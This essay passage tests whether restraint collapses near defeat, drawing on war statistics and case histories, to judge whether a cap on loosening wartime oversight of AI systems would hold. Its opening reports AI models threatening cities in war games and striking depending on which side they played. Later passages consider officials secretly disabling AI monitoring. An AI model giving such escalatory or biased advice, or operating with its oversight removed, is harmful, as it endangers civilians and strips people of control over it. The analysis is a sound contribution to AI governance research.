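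Some of this variation comes from the tests rather than the models. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88 percent of its moves in Payne and Alloui-Cros's longest matches but 50 percent of the time in Affonso's games, which had different rules and opponents. A model's behavior in a simple game may also be a poor predictor of its behavior in a crisis. The four Claude Sonnet and Opus models that Affonso tested were the most cooperative of all 25 models, but the older Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly threatened cities in Payne's war games.

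Tests of newer models have not settled the matter. In an informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to save 1,000 of their own civilians with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5's answer depended heavily on who the enemy was. It struck in 10 of 12 trials when it played the United States against China, but never when it played China against the United States. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The test had no deadline, but it raises a problem for any cap between two factions that consult the same model, because the model might urge one faction to hold back and the other to attack.

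Researchers could test the effect of deadlines better, and fairly cheaply, by running the same crisis hundreds of times with current models. They could add a deadline in half the games and vary which side was losing and how much it would lose if defeated. This would help separate the effect of a known last round from the gamble for resurrection, which Payne's simulation could not do. The test would still leave out the leader who asks for the advice. A desperate president could put the same question to several models and follow whichever one recommended the gamble, so a single model without an endgame effect would offer little protection.

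## Statistical studies of wars

The students and AI models in these experiments could not be ruined by losing. Governments and rebels at war have faced real ruin many times, so researchers can check whether desperate sides drop restraint more often. No dataset records how much oversight warring factions kept over an AI system. Most studies instead count attacks on civilians or breaches of the laws of war, because armies can also abandon these limits in the hope of a military gain. The results are mixed. Long and costly wars bring more attacks on civilians, but when states abandon restraint toward each other, they tend to do so early in the war.

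### Long and costly wars

Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, analyzed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 to find out why governments deliberately target civilians. The two most important factors were a long war of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down, and a plan to annex enemy territory, where the inhabitants might later rebel. The second factor has little to do with desperation, since a confident conqueror may also want to remove the inhabitants.

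Downes calls the first explanation "desperation", but the term covers more than nearing defeat. A government may attack civilians to save its own soldiers' lives even if it expects to win. Attrition is a feature of the war as a whole, so it does not distinguish the losing side from the winning one. The statistics therefore support the claim that governments target civilians more in wars of attrition, but not the stronger claim that losers do so more than winners.

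To test whether desperation was the cause, Downes studied Britain's starvation blockade of Germany in the First World War and concluded that the explanation was plausible. The timing fits, since Britain announced in March 1915, after losing hope of a quick victory, that it would stop all goods from reaching Germany, including food. Britain was in no danger of conquest at the time, but it faced a long war and enormous casualties. However, the timing also fits retaliation. A month earlier, Germany had declared that its submarines would sink merchant ships around the British Isles, and Britain presented its new policy as a reprisal.

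Democracy does not seem to protect civilians in wars of attrition. In *Restraint or Propellant* (2007), Downes found that democracies fighting such wars killed about as many noncombatants as autocracies did, and perhaps more. They showed more restraint when they could win with few losses. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes argues that democracies won the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq without deliberately attacking civilians because they quickly defeated much weaker enemies. A democratic government might therefore sincerely intend to keep an AI system under oversight and still abandon that intention if a war killed too many people.

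Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants without the Sword*, studied wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and also found that wars of attrition led to more deliberate killing of civilians. They found no sign that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva conventions, the main treaties on the laws of war, killed fewer civilians than those that had not, even when both sides had signed. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to put a concession cap in writing.

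Neither study could measure desperation directly, so both inferred it from the kind of war. But wars of attrition differ from other wars in many ways besides desperation. They give armies more time to commit atrocities, and they depend heavily on factories and farms, which makes workers there more tempting targets. A confident government might attack those workers for the same military reason as a desperate one.

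### When restraint first breaks

Treaties look somewhat more useful in Morrow (2009), *The Laws of War as an International Institution*. Morrow rated how well each side in a war complied with the rules on nine issues, such as prisoners, chemical weapons and the treatment of civilians. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of the finished book, says the data cover all wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991. Enemies usually complied to a similar degree. On a four-level scale, their ratings were at most one level apart in over 90 percent of cases.

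Ratifying a treaty made little difference by itself. States complied fully in 42 percent of cases where both sides had ratified the relevant treaty and in 39 percent of the others. But when Morrow controlled for other differences between cases, joint ratification made each side respond more strongly to the other's violations, by between 28 and 162 percent depending on the comparison. This discouraged some violations, but it also made a serious violation more likely to bring one in return.

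This result conflicts less with that of Valentino, Huth and Croco than it first appears to, because they studied only the treatment of civilians, the issue on which Morrow found the worst compliance. Any armed soldier can harm civilians, even against orders, and the victims usually can't retaliate. Reciprocity therefore has much less effect there than on issues that governments control from the top.

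Morrow also found that states that lost a war complied somewhat less than others, and that the weakest losers complied least. The effect was modest, about as large as that of a more intense war and smaller than that of the enemy's behavior when both sides had ratified. In that case, a state's own compliance fell by about one level when its enemy went from full compliance to none. The estimate also counts a state that eventually lost as a loser from the first day, even if it broke the rules while it was still winning, so it cannot show whether losing caused the violations.

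The dates of the first violations are more informative. Morrow found that the risk of a first violation fell by more than a third in the first ten days of a war and by more than half within a month. After a year, it was an eighth of what it had been on the first day. If approaching defeat were the main reason for breaking a restraint, the risk should have risen as the war went on. Once one side had broken a rule, the chance that the other would do so within five days was almost five in six.

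Morrow then looked for rules that had held for at least a year before one side broke them in more than an isolated incident, and found only nine cases. In five of them, neither side was clearly ahead, and in two the violator had the upper hand. Iraq was losing ground when it used mustard gas against Iran in 1983, but the fighting was still close to the border. Serbia was the only violator that was clearly losing. In November 1915, its retreating army forced about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners to march with it over the mountains into Albania, where many men on both sides died. The march looks more like the act of a collapsing army than a calculated attempt to win the war.

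These nine cases are good evidence that restraint does not usually last until one side gets desperate, but much weaker evidence that desperate sides keep to the rules. One minor violation in the first week takes an issue off the list, so the list would omit a losing army that went from killing a few prisoners to killing thousands. The list also doesn't show how many losing states still had an unbroken rule to break. If only a few did, one or two violations could be a high rate.

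Morrow argues that the early violations happen because a side that can gain from breaking a rule has no reason to wait, particularly if the enemy can't respond in kind. At the start of the First World War, France seized German merchant ships at sea when it should have left them alone. Germany could do little in return, because the British navy had confined the German fleet to harbor. A concession cap could fail in the same way. If North's AI system could use extra autonomy at once, and South's would need a year of work first, North's best time to break the cap would be the opening week of the war.

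Morrow found little sign that states punish a violation of one rule by breaking another. If one army mistreats prisoners, its enemy may do the same, but does not regularly start using gas. Morrow acknowledges that the evidence for these "firewalls" between rules is weak. If they exist, a cap might survive even after North and South had stopped respecting most other limits.

Chilton finds Morrow's tests hard to follow and doubts how well the results apply today, when wars between states are less common. One of the book's main examples is that about 4 percent of Western prisoners of war died in German camps during the Second World War, compared with 57 percent of Soviet prisoners. Morrow attributes the difference to the fact that the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaty and the Soviet Union had not, but Nazi racial ideology is an obvious rival explanation.

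### What defeat costs the leader

Leaders decide whether a state fights on, and some have much more to fear from defeat than others. In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans compared what happened to leaders after wars between states and examined how the war aims of Britain, France, Germany and Russia changed during the First World War. Goemans used the kind of government each leader ran to infer what that leader could expect.

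A democratic leader who loses a war on moderate terms will probably lose office, but can usually return to private life. A dictator may be able to stay in power after a moderate defeat by arresting anyone who objects, and faces ruin only if the defeat is total. The most dangerous position is in between, where a government has excluded and repressed enough people to have bitter enemies but is not strong enough to suppress them after a failure. Goemans put the German and Russian empires of 1914 in this group. Their leaders could expect to lose power after even a moderate defeat, and then to face exile, prison or death at the hands of people they had mistreated.

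Such a leader fares about as badly after a moderate defeat as after a total one. With the same values as for South's president (10 for victory, 3 for a safe retirement and 0 for prison), settling on moderate terms is worth 0 to this leader, and fighting on with a 5 percent chance of victory is worth 0.5. A democratic leader who can settle and retire safely gets 3, and so should stop fighting.

Goemans's argument therefore predicts that leaders in the middle group will keep their war aims high, or even raise them, when the war goes badly, because only a victory large enough to buy off their opponents at home would save them. This is the gamble for resurrection, and the type of government helps predict which leaders will take it. Goemans saw Germany's turn to unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 as an example.

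The main difficulty is that half-repressive governments are often unstable even in peacetime, so their leaders may lose power after a war for reasons that have little to do with its outcome. They may also fight on for reasons other than fear. What happened to earlier leaders is also only a rough guide to what a particular leader expected. The study of the four governments' changing aims helps here because it shows what they wanted at different stages of the war, but it covers only one war.

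If Goemans is right, lenient terms for a losing country would do little to stop its leader from freeing an AI system unless the terms also gave the leader somewhere safe to go.

### Rebels who are losing

Some studies of civil wars follow rebel groups from month to month, which provides data on defeat as it happens. Hultman (2007), in *Battle Losses and Rebel Violence*, used such data from 2002 to 2004 and measured how badly groups were doing by how many of their fighters died in battle. Groups that suffered heavier losses were more likely to kill civilians. Hultman argues that rebels who can't defeat the army try to hurt the government in other ways.

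Wood (2014) found a similar pattern but explains it differently. As Costalli, Moro and Ruggeri (2019) summarize it in *The Logic of Vulnerability and Civilian Victimization*, battlefield losses leave rebels short of resources, and they then turn on civilians. The difference matters because a losing faction might be tempted to make concessions to an AI system that could help it both pressure its enemy and replace what it had lost. Supplies from an ally might reduce that temptation if shortages are the main problem, but they would help less if the faction mainly wants to pressure its enemy.

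A month in which many rebels die is also a month of heavy fighting, often in places where civilians live. The government may have attacked because the rebels had started killing civilians, in which case the killings led to the rebels' losses. In another study, Wood, Kathman and Gent partly avoid this problem by looking at outside interventions, which can shift the balance of power suddenly. According to Costalli and colleagues, they found that factions weakened by an intervention attacked civilians more, while factions that benefited attacked civilians less. But foreign powers choose which wars to enter, and they may intervene when one side is already becoming more brutal.

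A weak army doesn't always kill more people either. In *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*, Chae calls a government's military strength a "double-edged sword". Soldiers in a weak army are more desperate and less able to identify their real enemies, but a strong army can kill more people if the government wants them dead.

### Italy, 1943–45

Costalli and colleagues tested whether desperation or a rival explanation better accounts for the killing of civilians in Italy, where the German side was plainly heading for defeat. After Italy left the war in September 1943, German troops and Italian Fascists fought both the Allied armies moving up from the south and Italian partisans behind the front. The Germans and Fascists killed almost 10,000 civilians. Costalli and colleagues argue that they killed more when the front was moving, because an army on the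 move has no local informers to identify partisans, its supply lines are exposed, and it fears that villagers will report its position to the enemy. If desperation had been the reason, the killing should have increased steadily as defeat approached.

The front was stable until the Allies broke through a defensive line south of Rome in June 1944. It then moved north for several months until the Germans settled behind a new line between Florence and Bologna. Because the front moved at distinct times, Costalli and colleagues could compare the areas it passed through with areas farther north that it had not reached. They divided the country into squares 25 kilometers on a side and counted the civilians killed in each square every month.

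When the front began to move, killings in its path rose by two to three per square per month relative to the north. When it settled, killings fell by about 17 per square per month within 25 kilometers of the new line, and by about 11 within 75 kilometers. The results held when Costalli and colleagues controlled for partisan bases and, in a more detailed analysis of one region, for the number of soldiers the partisans had killed. Retaliation also mattered, since each soldier killed in that analysis was associated with about five more civilian deaths in the same area and week.

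On September 29, 1944, German troops began a massacre at Marzabotto, where they killed about 770 people in a week. The American army was advancing nearby, and the Germans wanted to stop partisans from attacking them from behind. The killing then declined in the autumn and winter, although Germany was closer to defeat than it had been in the summer.

During that calmer period, some partisans and German commanders showed mutual restraint, as soldiers in the trenches had a generation earlier. A band that controlled several areas near Parma made a deal to leave German troops and communication lines alone if the Germans and Fascist police left it alone. Germany was by then months from total defeat, but restraint was possible because both sides could benefit from it immediately and each was still strong enough to hurt the other.

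This is strong evidence that desperation does not simply grow as defeat gets closer. It is weaker evidence that the movement of the front caused the violence. Every large movement in Italy was a German retreat, so soldiers on the move had also just lost a battle. Costalli and colleagues cite atrocities during Germany's advance into the Soviet Union as a sign that movement matters even when an army is winning, but their statistics cover only Italy. They also accept that desperation may explain the killings of April 1945, when violence jumped in the far north just before the end.

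For North and South, this suggests watching for sudden crises as well as the last weeks of the war. A retreating army that has lost its informers and can't tell fighters from civilians would badly want an AI system to read intercepted messages and pick targets, but would have little time to supervise it. If the front settled, the pressure might ease, but the army could find it hard to take back any access it had already given the system.

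### An announced date

A known last round is rare in war, but the United States came close to announcing one in Afghanistan. On December 1, 2009, President Obama said that American troops would begin to leave in July 2011. *The endgame* (Banerjee, Markovich and Seccia, 2019) reports that Taliban attacks rose sharply after the announcement and then gradually fell as the date approached. Senator John McCain had predicted that the Taliban would go underground until the Americans left.

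To explain this, Banerjee and colleagues model a war as a contest in which only the final position counts. In each period, both sides choose how aggressively to fight. Fighting more aggressively makes a side more likely to gain ground but also more likely to lose it. If both know when the contest will end, the side with the advantage in attacking should start aggressively and become more cautious over time, because it has less and less reason to risk its position. Its opponent should do the opposite. If the end date is uncertain, neither side has a reason to change how aggressively it fights just because time has passed.

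The Taliban's attacks fit this pattern if the Taliban had the advantage in attacking when Obama spoke. Banerjee and colleagues infer this advantage from his remark that the United States had to break the Taliban's momentum. Under the opposite assumption, the model would predict that the Taliban became more aggressive toward the end.

Another, simpler explanation is that Obama announced in the same speech that 30,000 more troops would go to Afghanistan first. More American troops meant more fighting and more targets, so attacks might have risen and then fallen without any withdrawal date. The date also did not really mark an end to the war, because the United States promised only to start leaving in July 2011 and later extended its combat role to 2014, and the Taliban expected to go on fighting the Afghan government. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the war is a single observation, which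 can support a case study at most.

Even without these problems, the Taliban case would provide little evidence about whether a concession cap would unravel. The model is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss and there is no mutual restraint for either side to break. At most, the case shows that a date can have its largest effect when it is announced, well before it arrives.

### Attacks on civilians and oversight of AI

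Loosening oversight of an AI system resembles attacking civilians in that a government drops a limit for military gain and pushes much of the harm onto others. But loosening oversight may also create a new power that later turns on the people who ordered it, a danger that a massacre doesn't create. Leaders who take that danger seriously would have a reason for caution that was absent in almost all of the cases in these data. On the other hand, an AI system's help could be obviously useful, while killing civilians often brings no military benefit, so oversight would be harder to maintain.

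The motives differ too. Some of the killing in Italy was revenge for dead comrades, and soldiers in many wars have murdered prisoners against orders. It is hard to imagine engineers removing an AI system's monitoring in a rage. They would more likely do it because an official had asked for faster results, so wartime violence that comes from hatred or poor discipline is a weak guide to how they would act.

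The ban on chemical and biological weapons is probably the closest to a concession cap of the limits that Morrow studied. Soldiers can't use such weapons until their commanders hand them out, just as a government decides how much autonomy its AI system gets, and gas can drift back over the troops who release it. The ban also had the best record. Morrow recorded no violation by either side in 79 of 102 pairs of enemies, though many of them probably had no such weapons to use. But soldiers under a gas attack know at once that the enemy has broken the rule, while South might not learn for months that North had stopped monitoring its AI.

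## Case histories: limits on fighting that collapsed or held near defeat

Counts of violations show when armies broke a limit. Case histories sometimes also show what leaders thought would happen if they kept it, because some leaders left memoranda, minutes and testimony. Anyone who looks only for desperate governments that dropped a restraint will find some and overlook those that kept one. A fairer test compares a collapse with a case in which the same country, in as much trouble or more, held back. Germany provides such a pair in 1917 and 1945, and Iraq in the 1980s and 1991.

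### Germany's submarines, 1917

Under the laws of war at sea, a warship had to stop an unarmed merchant ship, search it and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this could easily be rammed or shot. After attacks that killed Americans, Germany nevertheless promised the United States in May 1916 that its submarines would follow these rules. On February 1, 1917, it broke the promise and began sinking ships, including neutral ones, without warning around the British Isles.

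Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the head of the naval staff, had supplied the argument six weeks earlier. Holtzendorff (1916), in *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, told the army command that Germany needed to decide the war before autumn 1917. Otherwise all sides would end up exhausted, which would be a disaster for Germany. About 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain. Holtzendorff expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month and to frighten off two fifths of the 3 million tons that belonged to neutral countries. After five months, Britain would have lost

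5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 million tons,

or 39 percent of the total. (The English translation has traffic falling "to" 39 percent, but Holtzendorff's own figures give a fall of 39 percent.) The world grain harvest had been poor, so Britain would have to ask for peace before the next one. Submarines that kept to the rules would cut the traffic by only about 18 percent. Holtzendorff wanted to avoid war with the United States if possible, but thought that few American soldiers could cross the Atlantic in time to matter. By his calculations, this was Germany's last opportunity.

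*Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) collects the findings of a 1920 German parliamentary inquiry and the memoirs of several men involved in the decision to launch an all-out submarine campaign. The memoirs call for some caution, since their writers knew how the war had ended and had reputations to protect. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg recalled that in December 1916 General Ludendorff told the government that Germany would lose without such a campaign.

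Germany's position had looked worst in late August 1916, when Romania joined its enemies. Ludendorff and Field Marshal Hindenburg, who had just taken over the army, then advised against unrestricted submarine warfare because Germany could not take on another opponent. They pressed for it only after beating Romania, and Holtzendorff also wrote that Germany's situation had improved. This timing does not fit a simple account of desperation. These men were worried about the longer run. Bethmann explained that the enemy's advantage kept growing while the blockade wore Germany down and its new recruits became fewer and worse.

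Germany's leaders therefore broke the limit when they were fairly strong but expected to weaken. This fits the theory that a declining side fights before the balance shifts better than it fits a desperate attempt on the eve of collapse. It could still have been a gamble for resurrection, as Goemans and Fey argue, because the generals saw no other route to a peace they could accept. But they did not think success was unlikely. According to *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, the navy had "guaranteed" the campaign's success with slide-rule calculations. Bethmann did regard it as a gamble. He thought nobody could prove that it would succeed or that it would fail, and that failure would bring the worst possible end to the war.

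Bethmann and his deputy, Karl Helfferich, were the main opponents. In March 1916, Bethmann had persuaded the emperor to refuse a similar plan by arguing that Germany had too few submarines. By January 1917 Germany had more, and Bethmann had lost most of his political support. The Centre Party had announced that it would back whatever Hindenburg and Ludendorff decided, which gave them a majority in parliament. On January 8, the military leaders agreed to have Bethmann replaced if he refused to cooperate. The next day, in a meeting of about half an hour at the emperor's headquarters in Pless, Bethmann said he could not advise the emperor to overrule his commanders. He stayed in office, and later said that resigning would have changed nothing because the emperor could easily find a chancellor who wanted the campaign.

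For several months, the submarines sank as much shipping as the navy had promised. Britain started sending merchant ships in protected convoys and fought on. The United States entered the war on April 6.

Germany also had a chance to reconsider before the campaign began, when President Wilson renewed an offer on January 26 to help arrange peace talks. The navy told Bethmann that some submarines had already left port and that it could not call them back. The inquiry doubted this, but concluded that nobody in Berlin would have had the power to stop the campaign anyway. If a government had loosened its oversight of an AI system, the system could likewise be hard to bring back under control, and the officials who depended on its help might not want to try.

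### Germany's nerve agents, 1945

In early 1945, Germany was far closer to destruction than it had been in 1917. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender and were advancing from both sides. Germany had two nerve agents that its enemies lacked, tabun and sarin, but never used them in battle.

Much of what is known about the decision comes from men on trial at Nuremberg, who had strong reason to present themselves as a restraining influence. One was Otto Ambros, a chemist at the company IG Farben. In testimony printed in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal Volume VII*, he described a meeting with Hitler on May 15, 1943. For most types of poison gas, Germany had less than half of what its generals wanted. Hitler asked what the other side had, and remarked that Germany alone had tabun. Ambros replied that scientists had published work on tabun as early as 1902 and that a patent described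 sarin. He added that other countries would soon be able to make much more of both than Germany could, according to PHDN's copy of the next page.

Ambros was wrong if he thought the Allies were close to having nerve agents, but they did have large stocks of older gases and enough bombers to deliver them. Fear of retaliation can thus restrain a government even when it misjudges what the enemy has. North might similarly keep a concession cap because it overestimated South's AI system. That restraint would last only until North's spies corrected the mistake.

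In Famous Trials' *Cross-Examination of Albert Speer*, Hitler's armaments minister says that in the autumn of 1944 the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, the labor leader Robert Ley and Hitler's secretary Martin Bormann wanted to intensify the war by every possible means, and that their associates discussed using the nerve gases tabun and sarin. Army officers considered this insane because the Allies controlled the air and could have answered with gas attacks on unprotected German cities. Speer says he asked Hitler in October for permission to stop production, and Hitler refused. In November, by his account, he stopped supplying the chemicals the factories needed to make the gases, and production slowed to a halt by about the end of the year.

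German commanders also tried to avoid an accidental gas war. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, found that in February 1945 they ordered chemical stocks in the enemy's path removed and gave them priority on the few trains and trucks still running. They feared that if they blew the stocks up, the Allies might mistake the escaping gas for an attack. On April 18, an accident at a depot in central Germany contaminated the area for twenty kilometers around. The high command proposed telling the Allies where its remaining stocks were. Hitler vetoed this, but nobody used gas. Legro also mentions an earlier historian's suggestion that Hitler ordered gas attacks at the very end and officers did not carry them out, but the evidence is uncertain.

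Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 but did not use gas against the Allies in 1945, when it was closer to defeat, so the approach of defeat is not enough by itself to end restraint. One reason for the difference is that the navy promised victory within five months in 1917, while few officers in 1945 thought gas would bring anything but worse bombing. Gas was therefore a poor gamble for resurrection. The enemy's response would also have come sooner in 1945, because Allied bombers could have dropped gas on German cities within days, whereas in 1917 the Germans expected the American army to arrive too late.

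Moral objections cannot explain the top leaders' restraint. Their government had used gas to murder enormous numbers of Jews and others in its camps, where the victims could not retaliate.

### Subordinates who expected to outlive the war

A ruler who expects to die in defeat may not care what happens afterward, but he needs the help of ministers and officers who hope to survive. They will have to live in whatever is left of the country, and the victors may put them on trial. In the repeated game, the ruler's discount factor can fall to almost zero while theirs stays fairly high.

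One reason Speer gave the court for opposing gas was that Germany should by then avoid any crime that the victors could hold against its people after the war. As a defendant he had a motive to say this, and he also admitted using forced labor from concentration camps. But a dispute over prisoners of war in February 1945 left some written evidence. After the bombing of Dresden, Goebbels proposed that Germany renounce the Geneva Convention, which protected prisoners. According to Dönitz's defense, Hitler wanted to be free to punish Allied prisoners for the bombing, and he wanted to stop German soldiers from surrendering in large numbers to the British and Americans. If Germany mistreated its prisoners, its own troops could expect the same in captivity.

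Hitler asked for the views of General Alfred Jodl, chief of operations at the armed forces high command, and Admiral Karl Dönitz, who led the navy. Both said that the disadvantages of renouncing the convention outweighed the advantages, and Germany did not renounce it. But according to notes of a February 20 meeting, quoted in the Nuremberg judgment on Dönitz (reproduced on the history website PHDN), he thought it better to take the "necessary" measures without warning and "at all costs to save face with the outer world". Dönitz claimed that he had meant measures to discipline German troops, but the judges did not believe him.

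Germany thus kept the public commitment, but at least one of the men who defended it was apparently willing to break it in secret. That distinction would matter a great deal for a concession cap, because an official who cares about life after the war may refuse to announce that an AI system is free of oversight but still agree to switch off some of the monitoring if nobody is likely to find out who did it.

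In March, Speer went further and obstructed a direct order. In a memorandum dated March 18, he told Hitler to expect the final collapse of the economy within four to eight weeks, and argued that nobody had the right to destroy the factories, power stations and bridges on which people would depend afterward. Extracts from the memorandum appear in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*, the record of the main Nuremberg trial. According to a letter Speer sent him on March 29, Hitler answered that if Germany lost the war, its people would perish too, and that there was no need to preserve what they would require for even the most primitive existence.

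The demolition order followed on March 19. Regional party leaders were to destroy industry, waterworks, gasworks, and stores of food and clothing, and the army to blow up bridges and wreck the railroads. Speer testified that he traveled to the threatened areas and talked local commanders out of it. He had explosives in the Ruhr thrown down mine shafts and gave some factories submachine guns to hold off demolition squads. A senior official in Bormann's own office held back orders to evacuate civilians. Speer said that by then officials would go along with almost any sensible measure against official policy if someone else took responsibility.

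Speer probably exaggerated his own part, but his explanation of why others helped him is plausible, because mine managers and local officials would need the mines and bridges themselves within weeks. The order also shows why giving a losing side a future is only a partial remedy. The German people had a future, because the Allies did not want to kill them all, but Hitler had decided that their future was worth nothing.

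A mutiny in 1918 is better evidence for this brake, because it does not depend on a defendant's word. In late October, while the German government was negotiating an armistice, its admirals planned to send the fleet out for a last battle with the British navy. Sailors on several ships refused to go, and some stokers put out the fires in the boilers. The admirals had to call off the attack.

Subordinates do not always restrain their leaders. In 1917, commanders pushed for the riskier course because they expected to win, while the civilian chancellor resisted. Fear can also keep people obedient. Hitler had officers shot in March 1945 for failing to blow up a bridge, and many other Germans went on killing prisoners until the last days of the war. People seem most likely to refuse an order when they believe the war is lost, can see that the order will harm them, and have a good chance of escaping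 punishment.

### Iraq's chemical weapons, 1983–91

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and was soon on the defensive. From 1983 it used mustard gas, and later nerve agents, against Iranian offensives. Saddam Hussein's government had reason to fear defeat, since Iran had the larger population and wanted to overthrow him. But Iran could do little to retaliate with gas, and Iraq faced only minor diplomatic consequences. Fear of defeat may explain why Iraq started using gas, but Iraq was still using it in 1988, when it had the upper hand and was attacking.

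In early 1991, a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in six weeks. Iraq still had chemical weapons but did not use them against the coalition. Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation. Before the fighting began, President George H. W. Bush had warned Saddam Hussein in a letter of severe consequences if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraqi troops still set fire to hundreds of oil wells, so the warning alone was not enough to restrain him.

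Saddam also had something left to lose, because the coalition had set out to free Kuwait, not to capture Baghdad. He remained in power after it stopped fighting on February 28. A gas attack might have persuaded the Americans to go on to Baghdad. This fits the theory that leaders avoid reckless gambles when defeat would be tolerable.

Later events support this interpretation. In March, a rebellion spread through southern Iraq and threatened the government itself. American-led weapons inspectors later concluded that Iraqi helicopters had dropped sarin-filled bombs on the rebels. Iraq's ruler had withheld gas during a defeat he could survive, then used it weeks later when he might not have survived. But the rebels, unlike the coalition, also had no means of retaliating, so the danger to him may not be the only reason he used it. Practical obstacles may also have discouraged Iraq from using gas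 during the war, since coalition aircraft made it dangerous to move or fire chemical munitions, and coalition troops had protective suits and masks.

Iran's wars in 2025 and 2026 do not yet offer a sound comparison. In June 2025, after the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran gave advance warning before it fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. It was at war again in 2026. The comparison depends on what Iran's leaders believed about defeat, and the records that could show this are not open. The second war is also not an independent case, because the first had recently changed both what Iran had left to fight with and what its leaders expected from restraint.

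### The last morning of the First World War

November 11, 1918, is a useful test of how a known last round affects restraint, because desperation cannot explain much of what happened that day. Allied and German delegates signed the armistice shortly after five in the morning, and it took effect at eleven. Commanders who received the news in time knew exactly when the fighting would stop.

Some American commanders kept their men where they were, while others went ahead with attacks. General William Wright attacked the town of Stenay partly because it had baths, which his soldiers had gone without for a long time. His division took the town but suffered more than 300 casualties. German machine gunners killed an American soldier, Henry Gunther, at one minute to eleven as he charged their position.

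The attackers were continuing what they had done for months, under standing orders to keep up the pressure. They were on the winning side, so they were not gambling to avoid defeat. Last-round unraveling does not explain the attack either, because it requires that cheating bring some benefit. The armistice obliged Germany to leave occupied France and Belgium within about two weeks, so the Allies would soon have received Stenay without a fight. The two armies also had not been observing a truce that either could break early.

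The morning is better evidence that commanders differ than that restraint unravels. Some stopped early even though the enemy could no longer punish them for attacking, while others facing the same deadline sent men to die for a town they were about to get without fighting. For a cap on concessions, this means a deadline might have little effect on most officials and still be dangerous. If several commands each ran their own copy of an AI system, one aggressive general could break the cap for everyone.

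### Limits that broke early

Two of the most famous breaches came long before the end of their wars. On April 22, 1915, less than nine months into the First World War, German troops released chlorine gas near the Belgian town of Ypres. Germany was not close to defeat. According to Legro, its officers were skeptical of gas but agreed to try it in the hope of breaking the trench stalemate. It failed, and the British were using gas by September.

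The bombing of cities in 1940 is harder to classify, because Britain had good reason to fear invasion. At the start of the war, Britain and Germany had agreed not to bomb undefended civilians. On the night of May 11, British bombers attacked the German city of Mönchengladbach, possibly without government permission. The government approved a wider bombing campaign on May 15. Germany did not respond in kind. Then, on August 24, twelve German bombers sent to hit aircraft factories and oil refineries missed their targets and bombed London, killing four people. Hitler had forbidden attacks on the city and sent the crews to the infantry as punishment. Churchill ordered a raid on Berlin the next day, and each side was soon bombing the other's cities.

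Danger probably influenced Churchill. On July 8, after France's defeat, he wrote that he saw no way to win without a "devastating, exterminating attack" on Germany by heavy bombers. Germany, which was winning, ignored British raids for months. Both facts fit the idea that the endangered side breaks a limit first.

Another explanation, from Legro, is that armed forces develop beliefs about the right way to fight, which affect what they prepare for and how they interpret ambiguous events. The British air force had taught since the First World War that bombing the enemy's homeland could break its will to fight, while the German air force mainly trained to support the army. An accidental raid therefore looked to the British like a reason to escalate and to the Germans like a mistake. Churchill had often doubted that bombing civilians would work, but when he looked for a way to hit back in 1940,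 bombing was what his air force had to offer.

The same idea helps explain some accidents at sea. On the first day of Britain's war with Germany in 1939, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, although Hitler had ordered his captains to spare such ships. German submariners had trained for aggressive attacks on trade. That December, a British submarine captain had a German liner in his sights but let it go because he felt bound by international law.

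Gas hindered the fast movement German officers wanted, and British officers disliked both the weapon and the scientists who came with it. Each side also repeatedly chose the most innocent explanation for gas incidents. When Polish forces used mustard gas against German troops in 1939, the German command assumed that Poland's leaders had not ordered it. In December 1943, German bombs hit an American ship full of mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari. About 1,000 civilians died, along with soldiers, and the Allies first tried to keep the cause secret rather than use it as an excuse to retaliate.

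Legro compared culture with three other explanations: the confusion of battle, mutual fear of a surprise attack, and the tendency of all armies to escalate. Only culture correctly predicted all seven outcomes he examined. This is impressive, but all seven came from one war and two countries, and a theory about beliefs is easier to fit to events when the outcome is already known. The German army disliked gas but still used it in 1915, when it was stuck in the trenches. In the summer of 1940, Britain prepared to use mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches, which suggests that an invasion could have overcome its army's dislike of gas.

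Culture also explains less about Germany in 1945 than about Germany in 1940. By 1945 the German army was trying to slow fast-moving enemies, and Legro notes that planners considered gas useful for this. Years of neglect may have left German units poorly prepared to use it, but the testimony about the final months is mostly about retaliation.

Danger and culture may both have mattered in 1940. Churchill looked for a drastic measure because Britain was in danger, and his air force's doctrine determined which one he chose. If this is right, a losing government would be more likely to free an AI system from oversight if its armed forces had spent years planning for autonomous operations. Their officers would probably also be quicker to read an enemy's software failure as a deliberate breach of the cap.

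### What approaching defeat explains

The table gives a judgment on each case. Here "the endgame account" means any argument that restraint fails because a side sees its end coming.

| Case | How the deciding side saw its position | What happened | Does the endgame account explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German gas, 1915 | Stalemate | Limit broken | No |
| German submarines, 1917 | Strong for now, but weakening | Limit broken | Partly, as a gamble before decline |
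| Attacks on November 11, 1918 | Victory within hours | Some attacked, others waited | Hardly, because attacking gained nothing |
| British bombing, 1940 | Danger of invasion | Limit broken | Partly, together with air force doctrine |
| Iraqi gas against Iran, from 1983 | On the defensive | Limit broken | Partly, but use continued when Iraq was winning |
| German nerve agents, 1945 | Certain destruction | Limit held | No, it predicts the opposite |
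| German demolition order, 1945 | Certain destruction | Hitler gave the order and subordinates obstructed it | It explains the order but not the resistance |
| Iraqi gas against the coalition, 1991 | Defeat, but probably survivable | Limit held | Yes, because Saddam still had something to lose |
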